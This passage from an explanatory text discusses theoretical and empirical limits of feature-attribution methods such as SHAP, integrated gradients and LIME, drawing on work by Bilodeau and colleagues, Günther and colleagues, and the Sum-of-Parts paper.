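- The set of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can do this.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear (integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions), so a feature's score does not show which way the output moves when the feature changes. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0.7 at the input and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Completeness then forces the feature's score to be +0.3. A second model might also output 0.7 at the input but fall there where the first one rises. If its outputs far from the input bring its average to 0.4 as well, it gets the same score. SHAP failed in this way on furniture prices, where its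 sign did not show whether a longer item would cost more.

The theorem does not cover LIME, because it is neither complete nor linear in this sense. Nor does it cover attention weights, because they add up to 1 whatever the output. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or deleted has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly settle whether SHAP can predict the effect of deleting it.

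LIME falls outside the theorem, but it can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested several methods on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked how well each method could be used to tell whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The version of LIME tested used only 100 random samples and altered numbers instead of deleting words, so the results are at best indirect evidence about text.

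The theorem concerns the worst case, and typical models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated how often the sign would be wrong for simple curves with random coefficients. For any complete and linear method, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. The proof requires a baseline that averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition. With a baseline fixed at 0.9, for example, the signs would disagree for only about 1% of the quadratic curves.

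Günther and colleagues later questioned how much of the difficulty comes from complex models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions a model could make on other inputs. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when the function cannot change or bend too quickly. They count LIME as a variant of gradients, but their proofs concern tabular data, whereas LIME for text deletes whole words. On their account, a score would be more useful with a guarantee of how smoothly the model behaves around the input.

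*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if their features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which would suit a pair such as "not charming" better than scoring each word separately.

In practice, a reader also knows things the theorem leaves out, such as what the words mean and what the model outputs on other texts. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning procedure might help, although they saw little sign of this in their experiments with SHAP and integrated gradients.

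They suggest querying the model directly. For a smooth model with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Many questions about text need far fewer queries. Anyone with access to the classifier can delete "dull" and see the new output with one query, whereas LIME uses 5,000 to estimate it. LIME's scores are more useful when the reader cannot query the model, or does not yet know which of many possible edits to try.
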